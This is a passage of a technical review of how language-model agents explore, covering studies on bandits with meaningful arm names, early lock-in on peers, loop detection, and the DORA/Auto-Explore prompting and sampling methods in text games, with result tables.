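The names of a bandit's arms carry associations for a language model, whereas a bandit algorithm identifies arms only by number. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how much these associations matter in *Semantic Bandits*, using ten-round runs and three arms with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main experiments, each arm always gives the same reward, so an agent without prior knowledge does best by trying each arm once and then staying with the best one.

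The researchers used random strings such as "f4tjo5" as control names for the arms. Other sets of names used ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), words of praise or disgust, or descriptions that require knowledge of the world to interpret, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing a field. The helpful version gave the best arm the attractive name, and the misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

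The table shows average regret over 10 runs of the farming scenario, as a share of the maximum possible regret. An agent that tries each arm once and then stays with the best one has a regret of 75 (25 + 50) out of a possible 500, or 0.15.

| Agent | Random strings | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Land types, helpful | Land types, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
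| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms were named with random strings, Qwen3 explored as well as UCB1. When an arm was misleadingly named "Highest", Qwen3 usually pressed it, received 25, and kept pressing it. It couldn't tell from the reward that 25 was low, and it rarely checked the alternatives. Gemini tried all the arms almost regardless of their names, except in a scenario where the agent recommends clothes to suit the weather. When the clothes that suited the weather gave the lowest reward, Gemini's regret rose to 0.56.

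The comparison between models is flawed because Austin and colleagues capped the reasoning of Qwen3 and OLMo at 150 tokens but left Gemini's unlimited. Gemini's steadiness may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than a better model. Each condition also had only ten runs, although the largest effects are far too big to be due to chance.

The models also explored much more when the researchers made the payments negative (−25, −50 and −75) but kept the differences between arms the same. In the plain bandit scenario with misleading ranks, Qwen3's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17. Losses apparently prompt the model to try other arms more than small gains do.

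Additions to the prompt could partly undo the effect of the names. In that same scenario with positive rewards, Qwen3 tried 1.7 of the three arms on average. A warning that names may mislead raised this to 2.4, and adding "Make sure to explore" raised it to 3.0. Regret fell from 0.79 to 0.47 and then to about 0.25. The same two additions also made the model explore when the names were helpful and exploring was not worthwhile, which raised regret from 0 to about 0.17.

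The order of the options can affect a model's choices even when their names mean nothing. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 rounds, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. The models almost always started with X, which was listed first. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, at least 90% of runs at temperature 0 still put 80 or more of the 100 choices on one planet. This doesn't lower the expected reward when the planets are equal, but it shows that a model can form a firm preference from no real evidence. When one planet was better, the models chose it at least 95% of the time at the same temperature, but the better planet was always X, so their tendency to start there helped them.

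### Locking onto one peer

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) turned the bandit problem into a delegation problem. An agent receives simple arithmetic questions and must pass each one to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answers correctly with probability 0.6 and Peer B with probability 0.5. Before every choice, the prompt summarizes each peer's number of questions and success rate, and includes a hint that a peer with very few attempts "may be underexplored". The summary and the hint are two of the three ingredients that worked for GPT-4 in 2024. The prompt also instructs the agent to reason carefully.

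Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds, choosing between peers A and B. All three tended to commit to one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it. Most runs ended with nearly 50 choices of A or nearly none, and in many the agent had settled on the worse peer. Runs of UCB, a bandit algorithm, clustered toward the better peer without such extremes. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models, but its runs split the same way. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes stayed with A even in a version where A was right 10% of the time and B 50%.

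The failure does less harm in the main setting than it appears to. With a gap of 0.1, an agent that gave each peer 25 questions would estimate the difference between them with a standard error of about 0.14, larger than the difference itself. No strategy can reliably find the better peer in 50 rounds, and always picking the worse one loses only five correct answers. The important finding is that the agent commits early on almost no evidence, which would lose many more correct answers in a longer run or with a larger gap.

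A follow-up on Qwen2.5-7B used success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and tested what kind of help the model needed. The researchers counted a run as locked in on the worse peer if the agent chose that peer in most of the last ten rounds:

| Help given to the model | Runs locked in on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50.0% |
| UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% |
| UCB scores from an external calculator | 0.0% |

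The agents behaved similarly when the peers were real language models. In one experiment, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different passage of text, and the passages needed to answer a question moved from agent to agent. No peer was consistently the best choice, yet the agents mostly consulted a few peers and had higher regret than agents that chose peers at random. In a mixed group working on graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Choi and colleagues had explicitly prompted the agents in both groups to balance exploration and exploitation.

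### How far the 2024 findings still hold

The original experiment used models from 2023, before companies trained models to reason at length. Later work supports some of the experiment's conclusions and narrows others.

Austin and colleagues found that a summary also helped a newer model, Qwen3-32B. In the farming scenario with random names, it tried all three arms when given a summary, but only two on average when given the raw history. Its regret was 0.15 with the summary and 0.38 without it.

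The claim that only one prompt in dozens works is probably no longer true of strong reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB1 on every bandit with random names, but those bandits had only three arms and no noise. GPT-5's behavior with two noisy peers is a reason not to generalize too far from that result.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what extended reasoning improves from what it doesn't. In its task, an agent can press four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the agent names the odd one out. The presses earn nothing, so the task tests best-arm identification rather than regret. The researchers calculated how much worse each agent did because it pressed the wrong buttons, and how much worse because it drew the wrong conclusion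 from what it had seen.

Extended reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points in eight models tested with and without it, including GPT-5, but it cut the loss from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as the human participants, but every model chose its presses less well than they did.

In this task, the best strategy is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be the odd one. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence. The bad presses mostly did not come from fixating on one button. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help more with interpreting results than with choosing what to test, whether the model tests too narrowly or too widely.

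Newer models can still show sound judgment in one setting and lose it in another. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models a stream of 60 tasks from eight families. The agent could make only three permanent tools, each of which would handle later tasks from one family. Three of the families supplied about 85% of the tasks, but the agent didn't know which. It does best to wait until a family appears a second time before making a tool for it.

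The researchers presented the same streams in different forms and recorded how often a model committed the first time it saw a family:

| Form of the task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or pass on colored balls | 4% | 24% |
| Keep or pass on number problems | 0% | 0% |
| Same, but keeping requires writing code | 92% | 39% |
| Build and run a reusable script | 99% | 100% |

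In the ball game, Opus wrote that it was still gathering information. When it had to write scripts, it started writing one at the first problem and mentioned the budget only when little was left. Both tasks involve a choice between committing and waiting, without the noisy rewards of a bandit, so they don't show how often these models would have a suffix failure on the hard five-arm bandit. But the results are a strong reason not to assume that a model that waits for evidence in an abstract game will also wait during practical work. A text game is closer to the practical work, since the agent has a goal and an obvious next step toward it.

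### Competing explanations

Weak arithmetic and memory explain part of the failure. Under the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the arm with the best average in only 52% of rounds, even though it had almost abandoned some arms. It often stuck with an arm that had a lower average in its own record. Adding the summary gave it correct averages and raised the figure to 99%, which made its choices almost entirely greedy. It still had suffix failures in six runs out of ten, no better than before.

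The calculator result in the delegation study doesn't contradict this. UCB scores already include a bonus for untested options, so the calculator provided the strategy as well as the arithmetic, and the model only had to pick the larger number. The drop from 23.3% to 0% shows that Qwen2.5-7B struggles to carry out UCB by itself, but it doesn't explain why a model that can read two success rates fails to explore.

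A summary may help partly by showing the agent which options it has not tried. In the noise-free bandits of Austin and colleagues, the summary helped even though there were no noisy rewards to average. It lists an untried arm with a count of zero, whereas that arm does not appear in a raw history. The problem is worse in text games, because a transcript records only the commands that the agent typed.

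Imitation of the context explains the 2B model's behavior well. Language models learn to continue text, and a text in which one action appears 50 times in a row is most likely to continue with the same action. Increasing model size seems to remove most of this tendency, since the 27B model rarely followed the most frequent action. In ordinary play, however, an agent's favorite arm is usually both the most frequent and the best so far, so imitation and greediness predict the same choice. Only constructed histories can separate them, and Schmied and colleagues tested these on models of at most 27 billion parameters, so imitation could still contribute to lock-in in larger models.

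Prior knowledge evoked by names has the largest measured effect, but it can't be the root cause, because models also lock onto arms called "Peer A" or "Planet X". It is also the only one of these causes that often helps. With helpful names, Qwen3 and OLMo beat UCB1 by going almost straight to the best arm. Names matter even more in a text game, where they give the agent a reason to try "open fridge" before "eat fridge". This prior knowledge hurts the agent when a game departs from common sense, as puzzle games often do on purpose.

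Training for task success is a plausible explanation, but it has the least direct support. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, suggests that common fine-tuning methods implicitly reward finishing in as few steps as possible, which would discourage detours. Wang and Xu's results fit this idea, since the rush to commit appeared when the task began to look like ordinary coding work. Both studies offer the explanation only as a conjecture, and neither compared the same model before and after such training.

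If training is the cause, the problem is probably which tasks it rewarded, since reinforcement learning on bandits made Gemma 2 explore more. But such training may only help on similar tasks. Wang and Xu trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ball game until its rate of committing at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. The improvement carried over when they replaced the balls with coins or arrows, but not to the model's choices about scripts.

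## Prompts that switch the agent between exploring and acting greedily

Prompted models tend to settle on an option too early, and a general hint to explore does little to prevent this. Another approach is to ask the model on every turn whether it should explore and, if it answers yes, to let a program handle part of the turn. Gurjar and colleagues built Auto-Explore, the DORA variant they recommend for text games, around this question.

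### The decision step in Auto-Explore

Before each command, a mode-switching prompt tells the model to choose between GREEDY and EXPLORE. The model should answer GREEDY if it knows its goal and how to achieve it, and is confident about its next command. It should answer EXPLORE only if it is stuck in a loop or unsure what to do next. It must answer with a single line of JSON, such as `{"mode":"GREEDY"}`, and no explanation. The temperature is 0.2, so the model would nearly always give the same answer to the same history.

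If the answer is GREEDY, the model writes one command at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token. Nothing on this branch stops the agent from repeating a command that has just failed.

If the answer is EXPLORE, a second prompt asks the model to set lambda, which controls how strongly the later choice favors the top-scored command. The prompt states that lower values mean more exploration and again requires JSON, such as `{"lambda":0.5}`. In the games, the models' values ranged from 0 to 10 with a median of 2.5, so the later choice was usually fairly loose. The model then lists 20 commands. A program deletes any that the agent has already used at the same observation, and a scoring rule picks one of the rest.

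Suppose the agent in the kitchen has typed "take pepper" three times, and the game has replied each time that there is no pepper. If the model outputs GREEDY, the agent may well type "take pepper" a fourth time. If it outputs EXPLORE, "take pepper" may appear among the 20 candidates, but the program deletes it because the agent has already tried it in response to the same error message. The agent then has to type a different command, perhaps "open fridge".

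The program therefore has a record of repeated commands, but it doesn't use it to decide when to explore. That decision depends entirely on the model's judgment of its own situation.

A greedy turn takes two calls to the model and an exploratory turn takes three. In TextWorld, Gurjar and colleagues measured about 360,000 tokens per game for DORA and 190,000 for Prompt Explore, the baseline that only adds advice to the prompt.

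### The same advice in a single prompt

Prompt Explore gives the model nearly the same rule as Auto-Explore, but the model never has to say whether it is stuck, and no program acts on the answer. In TextWorld, this advice lowered the average score of three of the four models:

| Model | Zero-shot | Prompt Explore | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29.20 | 23.12 | −6.08 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40.74 | 43.07 | +2.33 |
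| Mistral Small 22B | 62.25 | 50.60 | −11.65 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 63.95 | 61.95 | −2.00 |

Mistral's drop is far larger than the variation between runs, but Llama-3.1 70B's is within it. In ScienceWorld, all four models scored lower with the advice than without it, while in TextWorldExpress, three of the four scored higher with it.

The advice also did little to reduce looping. In TextWorld, Llama-3.1 8B repeated a command at the same observation 663 times with the advice and 612 times without it. In ScienceWorld and AlfWorld, the advice reduced these repeats by about a tenth.

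Auto-Explore beat Prompt Explore in TextWorld with all four models, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking the model a separate question about whether to explore. Once the model decides to explore, only Auto-Explore generates a candidate list, removes used commands and scores the rest. When Gurjar and colleagues kept the question and the candidate lists but picked from each list at random, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 15.33 in TextWorld, about half its zero-shot score, which suggests that the question is not enough. They didn't test the list and scoring without asking the model when to explore.

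### How often the models choose to explore

Gurjar and colleagues recorded the share of turns on which each model answered EXPLORE:

| Model | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4% | 7% | 11% | 9% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 42% | 5% | 68% | 40% | 13% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 17% | 3% | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 21% | 6% | 70% | 8% | 27% |

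They interpret the table as evidence that the agent explores in response to uncertainty. They read the rate as consistently high in AlfWorld and Jericho, where scores are lowest, and lower in environments where agents score closer to the maximum, such as TextWorldExpress.

The claim about AlfWorld mostly holds, since three of the four models explored most there. This makes sense because AlfWorld's uninformative replies to failed commands give an agent little reason for confidence. The claim about Jericho is wrong for Qwen, which explored three times as often in TextWorld and ScienceWorld as in Jericho. Mistral explored about as often in Jericho as in TextWorld, and more often in ScienceWorld.

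With DORA, Mistral chose EXPLORE on about 3% of turns in TextWorldExpress and 17% in TextWorld. High scores also can't explain the low rates in TextWorldExpress, because Mistral scored 43% there and 74% in TextWorld. A more likely reason is the large share of Simon Says tasks, in which a model can be confident about its next command and still be wrong.

Gurjar and colleagues also write that the gains in score closely follow how often the agent explores, but their own figures don't support this. In ScienceWorld, Llama-3.1 70B had the lowest EXPLORE rate of the four models but gained the most over its zero-shot score, 9 points. In AlfWorld, where the rates were highest, no model gained as much as one extra task out of twelve on average.

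How often the agent answers EXPLORE varies as much between models as between games. In the same TextWorld games, Qwen answered EXPLORE ten times as often as Llama-3.1 8B. Some of this gap may be because the models got stuck at different rates. But the 4% for Llama-3.1 8B seems too low, given how often it was repeating itself.

### Loops avoided and loops escaped

Gurjar and colleagues counted a loop each time Llama-3.1 8B gave a command it had already given at the same observation. They counted the loop as recovered if the agent reached a new state within the next three steps.

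| Environment | Method | Loops | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Zero-shot | 612 | 3 | 0.5% |
| TextWorld | Auto-Explore | 185 | 36 | 19.5% |
| ScienceWorld | Zero-shot | 2,551 | 9 | 0.35% |
| ScienceWorld | Auto-Explore | 1,234 | 45 | 3.6% |
| AlfWorld | Zero-shot | 811 | 0 | 0% |
| AlfWorld | Auto-Explore | 111 | 12 | 10.8% |

Most of Auto-Explore's improvement comes from avoiding loops rather than recovering from them. In TextWorld, it had 427 fewer loops than zero-shot prompting but only 33 more recoveries. No other prompt did nearly as well. Chain-of-thought had the highest recovery rate of the others, at 3.6%, but it also had 673 loops.

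The two effects are not independent, because every repeat counts as a separate loop. If an agent types the same failed command 60 times in a row and then escapes, it has about 60 loops. Only the last three or so can count as recovered, so its recovery rate is about 5%. If it had escaped after six repeats, the rate would have been about 50%. One early escape can therefore show up in the table mainly as dozens of avoided loops, and part of the higher recovery rate reflects shorter runs of repeats.

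A small amount of exploration seems to have had a large effect. Ten TextWorld games of at most 100 turns allow 1,000 turns, so an EXPLORE rate of 4% means about 40 exploratory turns. If the loop counts cover one pass through the games, those turns could have directly replaced only about 40 of the 427 repeats that disappeared. The rest probably fell because one new command often takes the agent somewhere new, where its greedy choices are different too. Consistent with this, Gurjar and colleagues found that the average number of different observations per game rose from 14 to 32 in TextWorld and from under 3 to 28 in AlfWorld. Some of the drop in loops could also come from games that ended sooner, through success or failure, since the counts are not divided by the number of turns played.

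The same figures show a weakness in the mode question. An exploratory turn can't produce a loop by this definition, because the program removes used commands from the candidate list. All 185 remaining loops in TextWorld must have happened on turns when the model answered GREEDY, although the instruction in the prompt was to choose EXPLORE when stuck in a loop. A first repeat may not count as being stuck, but that explanation is less plausible for ScienceWorld, where the model repeated itself 1,234 times and answered EXPLORE on at most about 270 turns.

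### Whether a loop detector would do better

The main objection to a mode-switching prompt is that the model must notice it is stuck before it can get help, and a stuck model may be the worst judge of that. A program can instead find exact repeats by comparing text. Gurjar and colleagues describe an explicit signal of this kind as a promising extension, and Auto-Explore already stores the information a detector would need.

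*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) directly tests whether agents that operate websites notice when they are stuck in a loop. It gives a model a history in which the model has already repeated the same failed action, in some cases six times, and checks what the model does next. The ideal response is to acknowledge the repetition and do something else.

A record of past actions helps agents avoid repeating themselves, but not reliably. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that solve coding problems through a series of tool calls, and defined a loop as a repeated call that returns the same result as before. Qwen3-8B immediately repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when that call was visible in the history, and in 48.8% when the researchers deleted the record of it. But over whole tasks with the full history visible, 29% of runs still contained at least one loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro,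 a more capable model, looped in 21% of tasks with its full history.

Detection alone did not fix the problem. Chen and colleagues added several controls to Qwen3-8B, which solved 25.1% of tasks without them while working from a summarized history:

| Control | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1% |
| Refuse a repeated call and return the earlier result with a warning | 25.3% |
| Have the model write a critique of its own behavior when stuck | 24.3% |
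| Remind the model when it is stuck | 23.7% |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | 21.7% |

With 300 tasks, chance can move these percentages by a few points, so none of the controls clearly helped. Refusing repeated calls also didn't make the agent less likely to propose them. It proposed a repeat in 71% of tasks with the blocker and 70% without it. The agent had trouble finding a better action, and a detector can't suggest one.

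Loops may also be a symptom of a task that is too hard for the model. In the six models Chen and colleagues compared, 59.5% of runs with loops failed, against 33.4% of runs without them, but harder tasks probably cause both loops and failures. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeats, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but success hardly changed. The same training raised success by about 7 points in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, so breaking loops seems to help more when the model has a better alternative.

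Detection works better when a program also forces the agent to change its action. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested this on small models that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Rules flag suspicious repetition, such as a third click on nearly the same spot within the last few actions, or a cycle of two to four actions. The model then checks whether it is stuck. If it decides that it is, it generates four alternative actions, a program removes those that match the repeated pattern, and the agent carries out one of the rest. This is close to the exploratory branch of Auto-Explore, except that a rule is applied before the model makes its own judgment.

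The full system raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 35.3% to 38.8%. A version that detected loops and only added a warning to the prompt reached 37.0%. After these warnings, the agent repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time.

The 38.8% overstates the effect of loop recovery because the system also checked whether the agent was stopping too early. The 8-billion-parameter model received only the loop component, so it provides better evidence of that effect. Its success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8%, a small gain given that repeated trials varied by about one point.

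Practical coding agents sometimes go further and stop the run. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that acts within three repetitions and pauses the agent until someone allows it to continue. The paper's rationale is that a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a pause. A text-game agent has nobody to ask, so after a pause it would have to be forced to try a different action.

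Detectors also make mistakes. When Lee and Choi set theirs to act on the second repeat instead of the third, the 8-billion-parameter model's gain almost disappeared, probably because the detector interrupted useful repeats. Trying the same command again can make sense in a text game with random outcomes. A detector that looks only for identical commands in a row would also miss an agent that walks in circles. One of Gurjar and colleagues' zero-shot agents wandered between a shed, a backyard and a garden until the game ended, and never reached the kitchen.

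Repetition is also only half of Auto-Explore's rule. An agent can be lost without repeating itself, and comparing its past commands won't show that it doesn't know where the pepper is. The best trigger would probably combine a program that forces exploration after clear repetition with an option for the model to ask for it when uncertain. These studies did not test that combination in text games. Their results suggest that it would help Llama-3.1 8B escape some of the loops it fails to report, but that how much it helped would depend on the quality of the alternatives.

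### Why a fixed schedule suits a bandit but not a game

Scheduled DORA, the variant for bandits, doesn't ask the model to set lambda. It raises lambda from a minimum to a maximum along a fixed curve. After $t$ turns of a run of $T$ turns, lambda has covered this share of its range:

$$s(t) = \frac{e^{kt/T} - 1}{e^{k} - 1}.$$

With $k = 5$, the value Gurjar and colleagues use, lambda rises slowly at first. Halfway through the run it has covered 8% of its range, and after 80% of the run it has covered 36%. The agent therefore favors the top-scored option only weakly for most of the run, and strongly only near the end.

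This suits a bandit problem because the need for exploration falls predictably. The agent starts out knowing nothing about the five buttons and learns more with every press.

In a game, the need for exploration can rise at any time. An agent that has just read the recipe may know what to do for the next ten turns, then need to search again when an ingredient is missing. Under a schedule that reduces exploration over time, the agent explores freely during the easy early part and acts almost greedily if it gets stuck near the end. Its early experiments can also do lasting damage, unlike in a bandit problem.

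Gurjar and colleagues compared the two variants in TextWorld. The zero-shot scores are averages of three runs, and the others come from a single run:

| Model | Zero-shot | Scheduled DORA | Auto-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29.20 | 5.83 | 42.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40.74 | 21.00 | 41.89 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 62.25 | 9.17 | 69.57 |

The gaps between the two variants are so large that having only a single run doesn't matter much. Exploring on a schedule did far worse than adding no exploration.

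It is less clear that timing is the reason. Gurjar and colleagues conclude that exploration has to respond to the agent's current state, but the scheduled agent may simply have explored too much. Under Auto-Explore, Mistral acted greedily on 83% of turns. The paper doesn't compare Auto-Explore with an agent that explores at the same overall rate but on randomly chosen turns, which would be a fair test of timing.

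Some evidence from desktop tasks suggests that too much intervention is harmful regardless of timing. When Lee and Choi generated alternative actions at every step instead of only at suspicious points, their 30-billion-parameter model's success rate fell to 23.5%, compared with 35.3% without intervention.

### Exploring first and acting afterwards

The simplest method is to switch once, from exploring to acting. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this Explore-then-Act in *Look Before You Leap*. They place the agent in an environment without a task and prompt it to find out how everything works by testing actions rather than relying on assumptions. The agent explores for up to a set number of steps, but can stop earlier when it thinks it has seen enough. It then writes a summary of what it found, such as where objects are, which actions work and what they require. The researchers add this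 summary to the prompt before giving an agent a task.

To measure the first phase separately from the second, Ye and colleagues introduced *Exploration Checkpoint Coverage*. For each environment, a program extracts a list of facts from the game's internal record. They include locations the agent can reach, objects it can use and actions that work on them. If there are $M$ such checkpoints, coverage is the share that the agent finds:

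$$\text{ECC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \text{ found during exploration}].$$

The program checks this by matching text in the game's replies. Visiting a room, seeing an object after an interaction, and successfully using an action such as opening a drawer all count. The measure is therefore objective and easy to compute, but it rewards breadth and counts a fact even if the agent leaves it out of its summary.

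The researchers tested seven explorers for up to 100 steps in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game about gathering materials and crafting items from hidden recipes. They gave the summaries to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, so that differences in its success would come from the quality of the exploration. The table shows averages over the three environments. "Task-trained" models were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion.

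| Explorer | Checkpoints covered | Change in task success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task-trained | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, task-trained | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Every explorer that covered less than a third of the checkpoints made the acting agent perform slightly worse. Ye and colleagues attribute this to incomplete or misleading summaries that distract the acting agent. Another of their experiments also suggests that a little exploration can be worse than none. After only ten steps in ALFWorld, even an agent they had trained to explore lowered the acting agent's success.

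Among the weak explorers, however, more coverage did not mean smaller losses. Qwen3-4B covered more than its task-trained version but caused larger losses. Most of these losses are only a point or two, so their order may be noise. The benefit from Claude Opus 4.5 is much clearer, with gains in all three environments, the largest being 11.7 points in ScienceWorld.

Weak explorers failed in different ways. In ScienceWorld, Llama 3.1 8B used nearly all of its 100 steps but covered only 34% of the checkpoints, while Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89% in the same number of steps. The task-trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about seven steps. A longer exploration phase would not have helped a model that ends it early, and would have done little for one that keeps returning to the same places.

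Task-only training reduced average coverage by about 10 percentage points in both Qwen models. Because this result compares the same models before and after training, it is better evidence that such training can discourage exploration than the conjectures about website and coding agents. In one ALFWorld bedroom, a task-trained agent typed "done" on its first turn, although its summary listed the furniture and included a note that it still needed to explore. In a kitchen task, the task-trained agent spent its last five turns on "cool mug 1 with fridge 1", which failed each time because the agent was not at the fridge. An agent trained to explore, with a good summary of the same kitchen, finished in seven steps. These are selected examples, but they show how an agent that lacks a fact about its environment can keep repeating an action that fails.

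Ye and colleagues reversed the loss by rewarding exploration directly. They alternated ordinary task training with runs in which the reward was the share of checkpoints found, using five task runs for every exploration run. Qwen3-4B then solved 77.2% of tasks without an exploration phase and 79.5% with one, compared with 73.9% and 73.5% after task-only training. Among failed runs during ordinary play, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20%.

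The comparison that shows gains from Explore-then-Act doesn't adjust for the extra interaction. The agent with an exploration phase gets up to 100 additional steps, while the agent without one starts the task immediately. In TALES, exploration and the task would have to share the same 100 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 explored for an average of 62 steps in ALFWorld, where the known solutions in TALES take about 6 turns, so it would still have time to finish. In ScienceWorld it explored for 98 steps, which would leave two turns for tasks whose known solutions average 42.

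## Generating candidate commands and choosing among them

An agent that has decided to explore still needs a new command to try. Raising the temperature is the simplest way to vary a model's output, but it adds randomness to each token, while exploring a game requires a whole command that does something different.

### Temperature

Before writing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the model picks $v$ with probability

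$$P_\tau(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)} .$$

The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At temperature 1, the model uses its unmodified probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely token, and higher ones make the probabilities more even.

Suppose the agent in the kitchen is about to write the first word of a command. At temperature 1, "take" has a probability of 90%, "get" 7% and "open" 3%, and the model would follow either of the first two with "pepper". At temperature 2, the probabilities become 68%, 19% and 12%. The wording now varies much more, but the agent still tries to pick up the pepper 88% of the time.

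The formula doesn't distinguish word changes that affect the game from those that don't. TextWorld's parser accepts similar wordings, so changing "take" to "get" has no effect. A stricter parser may reject the new wording, which wastes the turn. In an example from Gurjar and colleagues, "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" also differ by only one word, but have quite different results.

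High temperatures also make nonsense likely, because a vocabulary contains many irrelevant tokens and raising the temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens share just 0.1% of the probability at temperature 1. Their combined share is about 28% at temperature 1.5 and about 88% at temperature 2. Developers often add a filter such as top-p sampling, which removes the least likely tokens before the draw.

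Gurjar and colleagues tested a range of temperatures in TextWorld:

| Temperature | Mistral Small 22B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.16 | 27.65 | 39.41 |
| 0.3 | 54.62 | 23.65 | 34.08 |
| 0.7 | 39.83 | 26.74 | 30.74 |
| 1 | 5.83 | 17.65 | 14.33 |
| 1.5 | 5.83 | 21.83 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 12.83 | 0 |
| Falling from 2 to 0 | 0 | 10.33 | 0 |
| *Auto-Explore, for comparison* | 73.59 | 44.62 | 44.74 |

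All three models scored best at temperature 0. Gurjar and colleagues attribute the lower scores at higher temperatures to invalid and incoherent commands. Cui and colleagues also use temperature 0 for TALES whenever a model allows it.

The drop at temperature 1 is surprisingly large, since the model is then only sampling from its own probabilities. A likely reason is that errors accumulate, because every odd command stays in the history and can lead the model to write more of them, and some mistakes in a cooking game are permanent.

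Lowering the temperature during the run did no better. On the bandit, this schedule mirrors the curve for lambda, which changes slowly at first. If the TextWorld schedule has the same shape, the temperature is still about 1.3 after 80% of the run, and the agent may already have ruined the meal by then.

The table is strong evidence against playing a whole game at a high temperature, but weaker evidence that DORA's way of choosing a command is better than raising the temperature. This is because the temperature settings affected every turn, whereas under Auto-Explore between 58% and 96% of these models' TextWorld turns were still greedy. A fairer test, which Gurjar and colleagues don't report, would raise the temperature only on turns when the model answered EXPLORE.

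Temperature also has little effect on exploration in some other settings. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers left a file containing the solution in the environment of a coding agent, gpt-oss-120b. The agent interacted with the file in only 37% of attempts, and this rate was about the same at every temperature tested. It rose to 53% when they prompted the agent to reflect as soon as it discovered the file.

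Moderate temperatures can still help in open-ended conversation. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measured how far the meaning of a conversation between models shifted during a run. The shift was generally largest at intermediate temperatures and smaller at both 0 and 2. The TextWorld scores show no such peak, perhaps because a conversation tolerates odd sentences better than a parser does.

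### Listing commands and removing used ones

DORA gets its variety from a list of whole commands. On an exploratory turn, it prompts the model to list 20 possible actions for the current game state, each a short phrase on its own line. The model writes all 20 in one reply at a temperature of 0.7.

If a program asked 20 times for a single command, the model would mostly repeat the most probable one. When it writes a list, the earlier lines are in its context, and lists of possible actions rarely contain the same item twice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *Verbalized Sampling*. They model the most probable reply to a request for one item as the most typical item, and the most probable reply to a request for a list as an even spread of related items. They also found that quality drops when the list is too long. They asked for 5 items at a time for jokes or stories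 and 20 for short factual answers, so 20 short commands seems reasonable.

DORA doesn't prompt the model for unusual or untried commands, so the list may well include the one that just failed. The program therefore removes candidates that the agent has already used at the same observation, whether on a greedy or an exploratory turn.

As described, the check catches only repeats of the same command, so "get pepper" would pass even if the agent had already tried "take pepper". If every candidate has already been used, the list will be empty, and the published algorithm has no step for that case.

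### Scoring and sampling

The program scores the remaining candidates using the probabilities that the model gave their tokens. For a command $a$ with $N$ tokens of probability $p_1, \dots, p_N$, it calculates the mean and the variance of the log-probabilities:

$$\mu(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i, \qquad \sigma^2(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\log p_i - \mu(a)\bigr)^2 .$$

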